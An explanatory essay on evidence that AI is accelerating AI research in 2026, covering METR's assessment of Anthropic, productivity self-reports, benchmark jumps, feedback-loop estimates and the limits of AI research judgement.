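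OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) focuses on how much its researchers use AI. In mid-August, coding agents in the research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, the agents had worked less in total than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

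A day of an agent's work is worth less than a day of a person's. Over half of agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Agents seem to help most with technical problems. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them. The number of experiments per researcher was also higher in August than in any other month since January 2025, but OpenAI points out that its compute had grown considerably as well.

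The amount of code written is a particularly poor measure of progress. Suppose coding takes up half of the time in a research project. If AI made coding instant, researchers could finish at most twice as many projects in the same time. So if they write eight times as much code, the average project must now involve at least four times as much code as before.

Some of this extra code may be padding, and some of it does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have happened. The company also says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

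In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Even a fourfold gain in individual output might not make the whole company four times as fast, because Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

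### How much faster has progress become?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure progress itself. They studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

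The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies'. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

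METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also warned that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

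Still, the result surprised well-informed people. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress continued at its old pace apart from one step up with Claude Mythos. The released models alone could have supported that view.

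If the pace of overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Suppose chips and software normally each account for half of the growth in effective compute. If chips keep growing at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall growth to double. Software research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, research output grows with the square root of labour when compute is fixed, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour.

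Cotra estimated a fourfold to ninefold gain in labour under a range of assumptions, then raised this to about tenfold because the faster progress has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from their internal models. The two figures are close, but Anthropic's is self-reported and Cotra's assumes a value of σ that nobody has established.

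METR's result may help us estimate σ. If σ is 0.5 and the weights are equal, extra labour can at most double research output. A threefold speed-up in software would be evidence against a limit that low, unless Anthropic had also begun to expand its compute for experiments much faster than before.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of the report stated this with less certainty, and METR calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's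 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended IPO filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't confirm METR's measurement.

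The public version of the index gives weaker evidence of a change. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, according to that month's *Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The score was ahead of the trend, but one model is not enough to establish a new one.

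An earlier acceleration probably had a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to older results on four measures of capability, then checked how well each predicted newer results. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for models that reason at length before answering. We would expect this pattern if a new training method had raised the rate of progress once. If AI were improving itself ever faster, we would expect a curve that keeps bending upwards. But several curves of that kind fitted almost as well as the straight lines.

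The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth, on which progress had not sped up, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. METR's assessment also relies mostly on tasks with clear answers, so nobody knows whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at everything else.

Even on a single measure, the apparent trend can depend on which models are compared. Anthropic states that the length of tasks AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. Its examples are a model that managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, one that managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and one that managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so growth would appear to have slowed if judged by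 these three models alone.

### Have there been sudden jumps?

Some benchmark scores rose far more abruptly in 2026 than the index did. In March the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well an AI works out what to do in unfamiliar environments. People could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1 percent. By November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

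Scores can jump like this even if the underlying ability improves smoothly. If a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 91 percent of the time will complete fewer than 1 percent of such tasks, while one that does so 99.5 percent of the time will complete 78 percent. That would still be fast progress, since the rate of mistakes would have to halve about every two months. Scores also depend on the setup. ARC Prize verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with software adapted to OpenAI's models, but it scored only 70 percent on the standard setup.

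The leap in mathematics is harder to dismiss, because people had wanted these results for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. By Grace's measure, this was more than 34 years of progress in half a year. The largest steps in the factoring record between 1988 and 2009 were worth about five years each. AI didn't do this mainly by finding counterexamples, which made up a smaller share of its results than of human ones.

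This is a discontinuity in mathematics, but it doesn't follow that general ability jumped by anything like 34 years. Many famous problems may be about equally hard, so a modest improvement could bring many of them within reach at once. Once a model can solve such problems, its owner can also run copies of it on the whole list at the same time, which no group of mathematicians could do. A computer can check a formal proof, so failed attempts do little harm. On the general index, the new record in November was worth only about four months of progress.

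A leap in one domain could still matter a great deal for a takeoff if that domain included AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. Much of AI research resembles mathematics in that a computer can quickly check whether a change has worked. AI software could therefore start to improve very rapidly while AI progressed more slowly in most other jobs.

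### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues test whether an acceleration would sustain itself by multiplying three quantities:

1. r, the returns to research effort;
2. how much research productivity rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient.

If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third quantity, they use Epoch AI's index, which rises 6.5 points when software becomes e (about 2.7) times as efficient. With these values, the acceleration sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

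Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At 15 percent per point, those 4.5 points would double research productivity, just enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling. At 9 percent, productivity rises only about 1.5-fold, so each doubling takes about a third longer than the last unless the company adds people or chips.

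This calculation is very rough. A gain of 11 percent per point would be enough if r were 1.39, the value that would make progress ten times as fast in 17 months, but the required gain would be 26 percent if r were 0.6. The 9 percent figure is also based on self-reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising recently. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet made researchers productive enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but think the newest systems are probably getting close.

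Even if AI research passed this test for a while, progress might speed up only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two computations that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that one 100 times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by just under half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Other gains have a natural limit, such as the full capacity of a chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing programs run faster. Claude's 52-fold speed-up was on a task of this kind, as was the work of the AI agents that helped set the factoring records.

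METR's doubling is compatible with either a temporary speed-up or a self-sustaining acceleration. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving, progress would be fast at first, then slow as ideas got harder to find. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old rate. Better evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration would be a rate that kept rising, from two to three to four times the old one, without faster growth in staff or compute.

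METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year, but this extrapolation is based on about a year of data from one company.

### Can AI choose what to work on?

AI is still much better at carrying out research than at directing it. Anthropic acknowledges that people are better at choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising when an approach has failed.

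The company tested this on 129 occasions when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. Various models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and a Claude model that knew how the session had ended compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 did better than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did better 64 percent of the time. But on another 127 occasions, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. A model that replaced the researchers would have avoided many of their mistakes but would probably have made others.

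In another of Anthropic's experiments, AI agents designed every step of a project to train a strong AI model using only the guidance of a weaker one. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

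Epoch AI found much weaker performance when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index. This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the index, including Anthropic's version. But Epoch AI's work is mostly research about AI, and a model could be poor at writing such reports while being very good at making training code faster.

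Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even with weak judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. This argument has some merit. If directing research were a twentieth of the work, people could keep doing it at their usual speed while AI made the whole process up to 20 times as fast. But bad choices waste experiments, so if compute is scarce, a million AI researchers with mediocre judgement could be much less useful than one would expect from their number.

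Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI would first become very good at coding and then gradually take over research. Predictions diverged beyond that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Even so, 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

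Field and colleagues invited 182 people to these interviews, looking specifically for researchers who had worked on self-improving AI or related subjects, so the results don't show what AI researchers in general think. The interviews also took place before most of the developments described in this section, so the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

Seventeen of the 25 expected companies and governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Progress is already harder to judge because the evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic depends heavily on unreleased models. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI. They found no public data on how much companies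 spend on running AI to do research.
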